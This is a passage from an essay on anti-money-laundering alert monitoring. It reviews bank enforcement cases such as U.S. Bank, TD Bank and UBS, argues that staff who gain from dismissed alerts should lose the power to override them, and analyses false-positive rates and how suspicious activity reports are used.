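Another setting prevented an account that had triggered an alert from triggering another under the same set of rules for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A 2013 review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth pursuing. In June 2013 the bank also found that its alerts on wire transfers covered more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some double counting, but it had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

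FinCEN puts much of the responsibility for these caps on the chief compliance officer, who limited monitoring to what an understaffed department could handle. No account manager imposed them. The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme had warned in 2009 that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin". When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing the caps or telling the OCC about them. When one of the new officials emailed a separate concern, the chief compliance officer reprimanded him for putting it in writing. In 2013 the chief compliance officer also removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

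An independent check of the software could have exposed all this, and the OCC had been pressing for one since 2008. The employee who ran the software wrote the bank's validation himself and had a colleague sign off that it made sense. He told the colleague that a proper outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands". The penalties eventually totaled $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also fined one former executive.

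U.S. Bank then reviewed several six-month periods for missed activity. The review produced 24,179 alerts and 2,121 late SARs, on transactions worth more than $700 million. The alert limits accounted for 1,528 of the reports. There were about nine reports for every 100 alerts, far below the 50% in the earlier tests. Those tests looked only at activity just under the limits, where suspicious cases are probably most common, and a single report can cover several alerts. So the 50% figure should not be applied to everything the limits hid.

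The bank also delayed reporting a customer whom its own investigator suspected. Scott Tucker ran an illegal lending business behind companies that Native American tribes nominally owned. In 2011 the investigator told supervisors that Tucker seemed "quite the slippery individual". The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no SAR. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it left Tucker's other accounts open, took in over $176 million more from the business, and reported him only after prosecutors sent it a subpoena in November 2013.

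### What TD Bank did not monitor

Bribery was a small part of the failure at TD Bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank's software did not monitor 92% of transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. It left out electronic transfers between American banks, transfers between accounts at TD, and most cheques. Most of this money was presumably lawful, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes it as a mix of lower and higher risks. But unmonitored payments could not raise alerts, so reviewers had no chance to identify the riskier ones.

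Senior executives held the whole bank to a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, compliance staff unsuccessfully proposed rules to cover the missing payments. The bank added no new rules between 2014 and late 2022, and removed at least nine. In 2011 it had also switched off several rules on large cash activity by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and it did not bring them back until late 2022. While those rules were off, two laundering networks, including Sze's, moved hundreds of millions of dollars that the rules might have flagged.

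In February 2018, TD's compliance executives discussed another American bank that had just settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing its alert thresholds. The department doesn't name the bank, but the date and facts fit U.S. Bank. One executive assured a committee that TD ran such tests on every rule, but TD had effectively stopped by the beginning of 2018, and through 2022 it tested one rule out of about 40.

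In a 2021 chat, TD's lead technologist for anti-money-laundering asked a colleague what "the bad guys" had to say about the bank, and the colleague answered, "Easy target".

TD pleaded guilty in October 2024. Four agencies imposed penalties on it totaling about $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *United States v. TD Bank* (2024). Three laundering networks had moved about $670 million through the bank's accounts. FinCEN, which imposed $1.3 billion of the total, found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

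### Wires that never reached the software at UBS

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, has much the same duty as a bank to report suspicious transactions. In 2018 it paid $14.5 million for failures that included poor monitoring of wire transfers in foreign currencies. It told FinCEN that a new system would be ready by mid-2019. The system arrived in March 2021 and did not work properly until 2023.

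FinCEN announced a second penalty on 3 August 2026, saying the firm had failed to properly monitor over 50,000 of these wires, worth more than $10 billion. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 61,500 wires and $10.5 billion.

Most of the causes were mundane. UBS had connected the new system to a partial feed of the day's wires, although a complete one existed. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of the wires never reached the software, and about another 12% arrived without some details about the other party. At one point the payments team shortened a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and wires with the new label stopped reaching the monitoring system. UBS had not built an error queue to catch payments the system could not process. Its monthly performance reports showed no problems because no team was responsible for tracing the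 data back to its source.

The missing wire transfers never triggered alerts, so no one had to override any. A rule allowing only independent reviewers to clear alerts would not have affected these transfers.

UBS did dismiss some alerts, however. Before 2021 its staff monitored wires in one type of account with a spreadsheet, which they ran at most once every three months. The spreadsheet sometimes picked up wires from other types of account by accident. Employees closed the resulting alerts without investigating them, saying the spreadsheet had "generated [them] in error". That was technically true, but the alerts were also evidence that nobody was properly monitoring those wires, and UBS did not follow up on that evidence.

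The penalty totaled $125 million, with $77 million going to FinCEN and the rest to three other regulators, according to Willkie's *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (2026). The previous record for a brokerage was an $80 million penalty that FinCEN imposed on Canaccord Genuity in March 2026 for violations it called "securities fraud-related". That description doesn't establish whether anyone at Canaccord neglected alerts, so the case can't be used as evidence for or against the pattern described here.

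### The pattern across the cases

The table sorts the main failures by type. A dash means that the type was not central to the case.

| Institution | Interested people | Management choices | Gaps in coverage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabobank NA (2018) | – | Exempted over 1,000 customers from review | – | $368.7 million |
| U.S. Bank (2018) | – | Capped alerts to fit staffing and ended the tests | Money transfers by non-customers | $613 million |
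| NatWest (2021) | Relationship manager's explanations went unchecked | Stressed quick closure and switched off some rules | Software read cash as cheques | £264.8 million |
| TD Bank (2024) | Employees took gift cards and fees | Held budgets flat and removed rules | 92% of transactions | $3.1 billion |
| UBS Financial Services (2026) | – | Delayed the new system | Wires missing from the data | $125 million |

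The dollar amounts can't be ranked in the same way because they measure different things. TD's $18.3 trillion is everything its software didn't monitor, its $670 million is what three networks moved, and U.S. Bank's $700 million is what the bank later considered suspicious.

Most of the damage in these cases came before staff reviewed the alerts, from decisions about which payments to monitor, how many alerts to allow and how many people to hire. Each decision affected thousands of customers at once, and few required anyone to think about a particular launderer. None of the cases centred on an account manager quietly deleting a client's alert. NatWest comes closest, but there the investigators closed the alerts themselves.

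The people who decided to mute, cap or ignore alerts often worked in compliance. In the case against U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer had no sales target but was trying to run the department on very little money. Someone who must keep costs down benefits when alerts disappear, much as an account manager does. A bank that looks for conflicts of interest only among its sales staff will miss this one.

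Employees had noticed a problem at all five institutions. Staff at the cash centre in Washington had smelled the banknotes, U.S. Bank's investigators had run the tests, and TD's staff had proposed the missing rules. Two people at Rabobank lost their jobs or their rank after asking questions. UBS acknowledged in an internal presentation in January 2019 that its spreadsheet was still not effective. The warnings reached people who could have acted on them but did so slowly or not at all.

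### What enforcement cases cannot show

These five cases can't show how common interference is, or whether it has become more or less common, because similar failures at banks that no one has investigated would leave no public trace. In several of the cases, discovery depended on someone outside the institution. The police told NatWest about Fowler Oldfield, law enforcement alerted TD to one of the three networks, and UBS found its missing wires only after FinCEN began asking about the new system.

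Small, successful interference is probably the hardest to find. A cap on alerts leaves a record in settings, memos and meeting notes, but a chat over lunch between an account manager and a reviewer may leave none. So the lack of such cases in the table is only weak evidence that they are rare.

Disputed cases are also hard to judge from outside. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that managers at Deutsche Bank had rejected recommendations from anti-money-laundering staff to report certain transactions. The bank denied that it had prevented any investigator from escalating suspicious activity. Both accounts could be partly true, since whoever makes the final decision may honestly disagree with the person who recommended a report. Judging the decisions requires knowing who the managers were and why they disagreed. Because SARs are secret, a bank also has difficulty clearing its name and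 can easily avoid a direct answer. The newspaper's account deserves less weight than the facts that the five institutions admitted.

The official accounts have a different bias, because they describe the decisions that went wrong and leave out the reviewers at the same banks who correctly cleared thousands of alerts on innocent customers. They are also not proof of what a report would have achieved. Cockerill thought the money could not have been effectively laundered without NatWest's failures, which is a strong statement, but about one customer. U.S. Bank's 2,121 late reports record suspicions, and some may well concern people who did nothing wrong.

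Most of the software in these cases ran on fixed rules, so they are weak evidence of how often people would interfere with newer AI models. A better model might have ranked U.S. Bank's alerts so that 30 investigators could start with the worst, but it could not have scored the wires that UBS never sent to its monitoring software.

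## The argument for taking override away from interested people

Enforcement cases show that some people with a stake in alerts dismiss them or keep them from appearing. They don't settle whether a bank should take away the power to do so. Account managers know things about their customers that the software doesn't, and most of them are presumably honest. A bank could leave them the power and punish the few who abuse it. The case for removing it has four premises:

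1. Some people with power over an alert gain if it disappears.
2. A wrongful clearance is hard to detect later, and the people it harms are outsiders.
3. Taking the power away from those who gain prevents more harm than the loss of their knowledge causes.
4. Logging and penalties alone would not protect outsiders as well.

So interested persons should not be able to mute or clear alerts.

The conclusion is narrow. Account managers may still report suspicions, and independent reviewers may still clear alerts.

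### Who gains when an alert disappears

Account managers with bonuses, executives with revenue targets and compliance chiefs on fixed budgets all have a motive to get alerts dismissed, though most of them may never act on it.

A ban on account managers overriding alerts would also bind honest managers. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats this as a normal feature of rules, which are generalisations and get some cases wrong. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. It works as a rule only if officials also apply it to the responsible 15-year-olds. The ban is likewise too broad when the manager is honest and too narrow when the reviewer is the customer's cousin.

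The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624 restricts the cousin's role based on the relationship rather than the job title. Under Article 13, employees with compliance tasks must tell the compliance officer about any close private or professional relationship with a customer, and the bank must keep them off compliance tasks for that customer. The cousin could still review alerts about other customers. Article 11 also requires banks to protect the compliance officer's decisions from undue commercial influence, which would cover pressure from an executive who has never met Pettifer.

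A harder objection is that everyone at a bank has some interest. The bank's profits pay the reviewer's salary, and a reviewer with sixty alerts can go home earlier by closing them. If any gain disqualified a person, nobody would be left to decide. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case "a misleading half-truth", because public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers and sometimes should. Article 13 of the EU regulation similarly exempts people who run a business alone, such as self-employed accountants, who have no colleague to hand the decision to.

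The premise therefore applies best to people whose gain depends on a particular customer or on the number of alerts. A tired reviewer's wish to go home is a good reason to check samples of their work, but not to take the decision away from them unless someone with less of a stake is available to make it.

The bank also gains when an alert is dismissed, because it keeps the customer. Governments nevertheless make banks police their own customers, which looks like the same conflict of interest on a larger scale. Barring every interested party from deciding might mean sending every alert straight to the financial intelligence unit. Most alerts turn out to give no reason for a report, so this would greatly reduce customers' privacy, and officials would have to go back to the bank with questions about many of the files.

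Banks also have an opposing motive to report customers, since regulators fine them for failing to. Leaving the decision to bank staff who don't profit from the customer is a reasonable compromise. It won't satisfy people who think the state shouldn't use banks as police at all, but their objection is to the duty to report. It gives no reason to let account managers decide how a bank carries out that duty.

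### Mistakes that stay hidden

When a loan officer overrules a credit model and lends to someone who then defaults, the bank learns of the mistake and bears the loss, so it has both the information and the motive to rein in the officer. The bank lacks both when an employee wrongly clears a money-laundering alert. The launderer doesn't complain, the fees keep coming in, and the bank seldom finds out where the money came from. The loss falls on the victims of the crime behind the money and on the criminals' next victims. These people may never have dealt with the bank, and they can't ask it to reopen an alert they have never heard of.

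Secrecy also hides mistaken reports, since a customer who doesn't know about a report can't correct it. Hidden mistakes are therefore a reason to keep the decision away from anyone who gains from a particular answer, including "report", and not in themselves a reason to file more reports. A bank that paid its reviewers for each report they filed would create a conflict of interest as bad as the account manager's, and the customers it harmed would be just as unable to notice.

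The account manager may also be the only person at the bank inclined to speak up for Pettifer. If the bank barred the manager from giving evidence as well as from deciding, it could harm Pettifer without her ever finding out.

### What front-line staff know

Suppose Pettifer's account manager has walked past her second café and seen it full of customers. The monitoring software has no data on this. If the bank ignores the manager, it may report an innocent woman.

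Like the teller who knew about the house sale, the manager can pass the information on and leave the decision to a reviewer. EU law supports this division of labour. Article 12 of the regulation requires banks to train relevant employees to recognise operations that may involve money laundering, and Article 11 requires them to give the people who carry out the rules access to all the information they need. But a bank has to make sure the information reaches the reviewer. At HSBC, what Jayesh Shah's account manager knew about his money never reached the officer who reported him.

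Taking the override away from account managers loses some of what they know about their customers. A manager who has known a customer for ten years may trust him without being able to say why, and a reviewer who reads this in a written note will rightly give it little weight. That is a real drawback when the manager is right. But trust without supporting facts is weak evidence, because launderers have good reason to win their account manager's trust.

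Whether a ban is worth this cost depends on four quantities. Let M be the number of missed cases that the ban prevents, and N the number of needless reports that it causes. Let H be the harm from one missed case and C the harm from one needless report. The ban does more good than harm if

M × H > N × C

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts deserve a report, and that account managers would wrongly clear 15 of the 50 and reviewers only 5, so that M is 10. Suppose also that reviewers would report 20 innocent customers whom the account managers would have cleared, so that N is 20. The ban is then worthwhile if a missed case does more than twice as much harm as a needless report. These numbers are invented, and good measurements of the real ones don't seem to exist.

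Banning account managers from overriding alerts does less harm if they can still submit evidence, because a reviewer will find a document such as a lease as convincing as they do. But letting them submit evidence can also reduce the harm the ban prevents. NatWest's investigators accepted the relationship manager's explanations without testing them, so keeping the formal decision out of his hands achieved very little. The ban therefore prevents much harm only if reviewers check what front-line staff tell them.

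### When the rule gets a case wrong

A rule that only a reviewer may release a held payment could have terrible results. For example, a bank might be holding a customer's transfer to a foreign hospital on a Friday evening, with the customer's son due for surgery on Saturday. If the reviewers had gone home, the account manager could not release the payment, even with a letter from the surgeon.

Schauer accepts that following rules faithfully will sometimes produce unjust or silly results. But people who are free to set rules aside also make mistakes, and a bank has to compare the two kinds of mistake. If a strict rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases and free judgement leads to ten, the rule is better, even though its six mistakes are easy to point to. Schauer thinks the better choice depends on who is deciding and what they are likely to get wrong.

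A softer ban would let account managers break it when the benefit outweighs even the value of having a rule, an approach Schauer calls "rule-sensitive particularism". But account managers would then be deciding whether a rule that restricts them should apply, and Schauer expects that people who reconsider their own role will usually decide they should have more power.

A better option is to follow the rule unless there is a very strong reason against it, which is close to what Schauer thinks American law already does. The bank can keep an independent officer on call to judge whether the reason is strong enough, so that the person the rule restrains does not control the exception. The account manager sends over the surgeon's letter, the officer rings the hospital, and the payment can go out that night. If the law requires the authorities' consent, the officer asks for that too.

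An honest account manager who is sure that a customer is innocent may still find the ban frustrating, and may reasonably think that closing the alert is right. Schauer argues that a system's designer can be equally reasonable in preventing this, and calls the situation the "asymmetry of authority". The designer has to plan for every account manager who will feel sure, and some of them will be wrong.

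### Where the discretion goes

Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. A ban on overrides by account managers openly moves those decisions to reviewers, and it may also give power to people nobody had in mind.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described how automation changed large public agencies in the Netherlands. Officials had once dealt with clients in person and had considerable freedom in deciding their cases. In some areas those officials had disappeared, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. They decided in advance, and for everyone at once, who got what.

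In transaction monitoring, an executive who can no longer close an individual alert but can still double a cash threshold has kept the more harmful of the two powers. The restriction must therefore also cover changes to thresholds and other settings that stop alerts from being raised. Those settings must be controlled by someone who does not gain from fewer alerts.

Taking override away from everyone with an interest in the outcome is hard. Article 18 of the EU regulation forbids a bank to outsource the approval of its criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A software company may propose the thresholds, but the bank has to approve them and can't blame the company for the choice. Under Article 9, at least the compliance manager, who sits on the bank's management body, must approve internal procedures and controls. The manager must also ensure that compliance staff have enough resources,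 and may well share responsibility for the bank's profits. So the regulation makes clear who is responsible but doesn't remove every conflict of interest.

The bank probably can't exclude the executive from decisions about the threshold, because somebody who knows the budget has to have a say. It can treat the executive like the account manager, as a source of evidence for the compliance officer, who decides.

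### Why not just log and punish?

A bank could let account managers keep the power to clear alerts, while recording every click and dismissing anyone who abuses that power. The bank would still be able to use the managers' knowledge, and it would avoid insulting the honest ones.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster examines how people restrain themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, lists several methods. People remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. A bank can use each method on its account managers. It can give them no means of closing an alert in the software, threaten to dismiss them for closing one, make a closure wait for a second person's approval, or not tell them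 that the alert exists.

Penalties discourage interested people from overriding alerts but leave them able to do it, and the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an account manager would save a $5,000 bonus by clearing an alert and has a 1% chance of being caught. If the manager cares only about money, the penalty must exceed $500,000 ($5,000 ÷ 0.01) to deter them. With a 10% chance, the threshold falls to $50,000. Losing a career or going to prison can easily be worse than losing either amount, and most people also have a conscience, but some TD Bank employees still risked prosecution for gift cards.

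Schauer describes two ways of punishing people who break a rule because they think they know better. An authority can punish every breach, including those that turned out well. This would deter people, but Schauer doubts that most societies would be willing to punish someone whose decision proved right. Or the authority can punish only the breaches that turned out badly, but very severely, so that people break the rule only when they are almost certain they are right.

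The second method suits a surgeon or a pilot better than an account manager, because the bank would need to know how each clearance turned out. It usually doesn't, so it can't tell an account manager who cleared an alert on a launderer from one who cleared an alert on a busy café.

The case for relying on logs is somewhat weaker in America than in the EU, because American banks need not document a decision not to file a report, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Article 77 of the EU regulation requires a bank to record its assessment of possibly suspicious activity, including the information it considered, whether or not it files a report. The bank must generally keep the record for five years after its relationship with the customer ends, so European supervisors will have more records to examine.

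American penalties may also become rarer. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that once a bank has properly set up its programme, regulators should be able to take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The proposal concerns action against banks, which could still dismiss an employee who cleared a friend's alert. But a bank that expects no regulatory action over isolated failures has less reason to look for them.

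A bank that removes the close button from account managers' screens still needs logs to find out whether someone has borrowed a reviewer's password, or why one reviewer clears every alert from one branch. In a bank too small to separate the roles, logging and an outside check may be the best protection available.

### Binding oneself and binding others

These restraints would be easier to defend if bankers chose them for themselves. In January, an executive could give up the power to clear alerts, expecting to be tempted in December when the revenue target is close. Nobody could then complain of distrust, because the executive would have chosen the restraint, as Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast.

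Elster once thought of a constitution as a society tying itself to the mast, as Ulysses did. By 2000 he had largely given up the idea, influenced by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth, and pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears.

Most restraints in a bank are imposed on people who did not ask for them, as when legislators bind banks or boards bind account managers. Because the person restrained has not consented, the restraint has to be justified by the harm it prevents to others. This is why the argument's second premise has to include harm to outsiders. If wrongful clearances hurt only the bank's shareholders, the bank could reasonably decide for itself how much to trust its staff.

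Self-restraint also lasts only as long as the person wants it to. U.S. Bank tested what its alert limits were missing, and stopped testing while the results were still bad. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the ancient Persians, whose kings could not repeal certain established laws. Banking law can similarly restrain a bank from outside. Under Article 11 of the EU regulation, a bank that removes its compliance officer must notify the supervisor and say whether the removal relates to the officer's duties under the regulation. The officer may give the supervisor their own account.

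Employees may resent rules that treat them as potential wrongdoers. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka's writing on democracy offers a reply. Regular elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all assume that officials might abuse their positions. Sztompka argued that these safeguards make it easier for citizens to trust officials, because they protect citizens if that trust turns out to be misplaced. On this view, institutionalised distrust implies nothing about the character of any one account manager, and it gives a customer or a crime victim some reason to trust the bank.

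The same reasoning applies to independent reviewers. A bank can ask them for written reasons, change its outside auditors from time to time, or require two reviewers to agree before an alert closes. But new auditors know less about the bank, and requiring two reviewers to agree leaves more innocent customers under suspicion. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each would wrongly clear 10% of the alerts that should stay open and refuse to clear 20% of the alerts about innocent customers. Together they would wrongly clear only 1% of the first group, but they would also leave open 36% of the second. If the second reviewer simply reads the first one's notes and agrees, the bank pays for a second review without getting a second opinion.

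### If nobody could override

Some people may want to go further and stop everyone, including independent reviewers, from overriding the system. This would certainly exclude account managers, and it would also prevent reviewers from giving in to daily phone calls.

A total ban on overrides needs a further premise, that the model does better alone than with an independent reviewer. Nothing in the argument so far supports this. Reviewers don't gain when an alert disappears, or gain far less than an account manager does. The comparison of harms was between two groups of people, not between people and software. Hidden mistakes also count against a total ban, because a bank that lets nobody reverse the model has little reason to look for the model's errors.

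In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 alerts deserve a report. Reviewers wrongly clear 5 of those and needlessly report 20 innocent customers. If nobody may clear an alert and every alert leads to a report, the bank misses none of the 50 but reports all 950 innocent customers. That avoids 5 missed cases but adds 930 needless reports, so it is an improvement only if a missed case does more than 186 times as much harm as a needless report.

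A defender of the total ban could fairly object that a good model need not report every alert. It could read the lease itself and report only the customers with the highest scores, and with such a model the further premise could turn out to be true. Schauer's comparison of six mistakes with ten applies here too, so one bad report that a reviewer would have caught doesn't refute the ban. But someone still has to show that the model makes fewer or less harmful mistakes alone. Aviation has had a similar dispute, in which some manufacturers built flight software that can override the pilot and others let the pilot override the software. Crash investigations give those manufacturers a good deal of evidence about who was right, but a bank that never learns which customers were launderers has much less to learn from.

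Banning overrides in both directions would need even better evidence. Reviewers could no longer report customers with low scores, such as the florist, so the evidence would have to show that the model identifies suspicious customers in that group better than reviewers do. Whoever chose the model and its threshold would also be making the final decision for every customer.

The opposite view is that a person must always be able to reverse an automated verdict. People hold it for two reasons. The first is that a person will catch the machine's mistakes, which is again a claim about performance and may not be true of a tired reviewer with six minutes per alert. The second is that people deserve to have a human answer for decisions about them, even one who is no more accurate than the machine. This second reason is strongest for closing an account, where the customer knows of the decision and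 can argue with someone, and weaker for clearing an alert, which does the customer no harm.

| Position | Who may clear an alert | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ban | Independent people, or software they supervise | Interested people do more harm by deciding than the bank loses by only hearing their evidence |
| Total ban | Nobody | The model does better alone than with a reviewer |
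| Always a person | Software or people, if someone can reverse the result | People catch enough mistakes, or customers deserve a human decision anyway |

The limited ban is compatible with the view that a person must always be able to reverse the software's decisions, because an independent reviewer can have that authority even if the account manager doesn't. That view also doesn't require a person to decide every case. A bank could let software close low-scoring alerts as long as a reviewer could reopen them.

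The European Parliament proposed a middle position when it debated the AI Act in 2023, under which people could interrupt a high-risk system except where their interference would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. The final Act left this exception out. Applying it would have required someone to know, at the moment of interfering, whether the person or the machine was more likely to be right.

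## False positives and who bears them

If nobody may clear an alert, a bank has to report every customer its software flags by mistake. The number of these customers depends on the quality of the software, but even more on how rare launderers are.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, and 1,000 of them launder money. Its software flags 80% of the launderers, or 800 people. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 999,000 innocent customers, or 19,980 people. That makes 20,780 alerts, of which 3.8% are correct.

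The software correctly clears 98% of innocent customers, but there are 999 innocent customers for every launderer, so even this low error rate produces many false alerts. For half the alerts to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of innocent customers, a twenty-fifth of the 2% assumed here.

Independent reviewers then open the alerts. Suppose they keep 90% of the right ones and clear 95% of the wrong ones.

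| | Launderers | Innocent customers | Share who launder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| Cleared by reviewers | 80 | 18,981 | 0.4% |
| Left after review | 720 | 999 | 42% |

Reviewers spare 18,981 innocent people from being reported but also clear 80 launderers. A total ban on overrides would reverse both effects, so on these numbers it makes sense only if missing one launderer does more harm than reporting about 237 innocent people. If less accurate reviewers cleared 30% of the alerts that correctly flagged launderers, the bank would miss 240 launderers and that threshold would fall to about 79 innocent people. Banning only account managers from overriding alerts would not change these figures, because reviewers would still be able to clear alerts.

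### Where the 95% figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) gives a wider range of about 70 to 95%, based on published estimates and interviews with 63 people from banks, regulators, police forces and technology companies.

The published estimates came from four consultancies: PwC in 2010, EY and Bain in 2018, and McKinsey in 2020. Such firms sell banks compliance advice, so they have a reason to describe the problem as large. Redhead's interviewees most often put the rate at 80 to 90%, but some may have been repeating figures they had read in such reports. The agreement between the sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

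Estimates of what banks spend have the same problem. Redhead estimates that they spend more than $54 billion a year on monitoring and reporting in the main markets. This figure combines two studies from LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. One gave a worldwide total for 2020, and the other, a 2017 study of Europe, suggested that about 30% of spending went on this work.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 large American banks, provides better figures. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about 4 per 100 alerts. The institute lobbies for banks and wants lighter rules, but these figures are counts, which are harder to distort than estimates.

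The survey doesn't show that 96% of the alerts were false. One report can draw on several alerts, and some reports start with a teller rather than an alert. Reviewers can also act on an alert without clearing or reporting it, such as by asking colleagues to update the bank's information about the customer. Subtracting the percentage of alerts reported from 100% counts alerts handled this way as false.

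| Source | Finding | Basis | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute | 4 reports per 100 alerts | Counts from 19 US banks, 2017 | Good, though from a lobby group |
| Denmark's central bank | About 5% of alarms reported | One large bank's alarms, 2019 | Good, but only one bank |
| Redhead's interviews | 80 to 90% false | Practitioners' estimates, 2020 | Fair |
| Consultancies | At least two-thirds false | Industry estimates, 2010 to 2020 | Weak |

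A false-positive rate of 90 to 95% is a fair guess for a large bank with an older, rule-based system, but not for any particular department, because rates vary widely between them. In the EY survey that Redhead cites, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. One head of monitoring told Redhead that frequent retuning had raised the share of alerts that led to a report above 30%, even with fixed rules.

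Alerts raised by employees are much more likely to lead to a report. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of them do, because staff have already checked for an obvious explanation. This doesn't show that employees should be able to close alerts, since the estimate covers only the suspicions they passed on, not the ones they kept to themselves.

### What a cleared alert or a report proves

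All of these figures are based on reviewers' decisions, and a bank seldom learns when a decision was wrong. The alerts that NatWest's investigators closed on the gold dealer all count as false positives by the usual measure.

In the example, 80 of the 19,061 customers whose alerts the reviewers cleared are launderers, or about 1 in 238, compared with about 1 in 4,900 among customers the software never flagged. A customer with a cleared alert is thus around twenty times as likely to be laundering money as one without an alert, but she is still more than 99% likely to be innocent. A bank can reasonably look at her file again if something new turns up, but it has no good reason to treat her as a suspect.

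A report doesn't prove guilt either. Even with fairly accurate reviewers, 999 of the 1,719 people left after review are innocent. The Bank Policy Institute describes suspicious activity reports as information for investigators and "not reflections of guilt". The law requires only suspicion, so a bank may have been right to report someone who is innocent. The economist Előd Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate and US Senate leader, for money laundering.

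### How many reports there are

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million routine reports on large cash transactions.

Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8%. Banks and credit unions filed a little over half of them. The totals probably differ because they count different things. According to Thomson Reuters, the usual statistics leave out corrections and follow-up reports on continuing activity, and the real volume is about 20% higher. The largest institutions file more than 500 reports a day, while an average community bank files less than one a week.

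In Britain, the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) has stopped growing. It peaked at about 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* record 866,616 reports between April 2024 and March 2025.

### How much work they take

The 19 banks in the 2017 survey had more than 14,000 employees working on Bank Secrecy Act compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. That comes to $3,750 for each SAR, although the money also paid for cash reports and checks on new customers.

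In a later survey by the same institute, banks said a report takes 21.41 hours on average, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The two figures cover partly different work, since FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, left out reviewing alerts and turning them into cases.

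False alerts could explain a good part of the difference. The 19 banks reviewed 25 alerts for every report they filed. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, as Nahimana and Gaba assumed, the banks spent more than eight hours per report, nearly all of it on alerts that did not result in one.

### How many reports the authorities use

Among the surveyed banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate value to an investigation. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study guessed 1 to 2%. All three figures probably understate how often reports are used, because an investigator can read one without contacting the bank, and an agency may need a report years after it arrives.

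FinCEN's figures look far better, mainly because they measure the share of investigations that involved a report. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, 88.6% of the criminal cases opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main suspect. At the FBI, suspicious activity reports or cash reports were linked to 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Both sets of figures can be true, because most investigations can involve a useful report even if only a small share of all reports are useful.

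A stricter measure is how many investigations would not have started without a report. At the IRS, 11.7% of new cases began with a filing, and SARs accounted for 89.3% of those, so roughly one new case in ten began with a SAR.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026) uses these numbers to argue that the whole system has failed. Anthony, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that reports started only about 275 IRS investigations in a year. The estimate covers SARs alone, and adding the other filings would bring it to about 308. The title also compares one agency's cases with every report in the country, three-quarters of which were routine cash reports. And a single case can use many reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, or about 437 per case.

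Anthony is right that users can find the reports useful without needing banks to send so many. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of the users who responded considered the data valuable for detecting or deterring crime, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. Users are also likely to value a database they can search for free. In 2022 GAO, the US government's audit office, recommended in *Bank Secrecy Act* that the Justice Department improve how it collects data on the use of reports.

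### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

A bank risks more by failing to file a report than by filing a needless one. Jim Richards, who once ran anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo, told Thomson Reuters that he had never heard of an institution being punished for filing too many suspicious activity reports (SARs). This imbalance encourages the defensive reporting that the Wolfsberg Group describes. Greg Baer complained to the US Senate on behalf of large banks that examiners look at the number of alerts and reports without knowing whether any of them helped catch a criminal (*Testimony of Greg Baer*).

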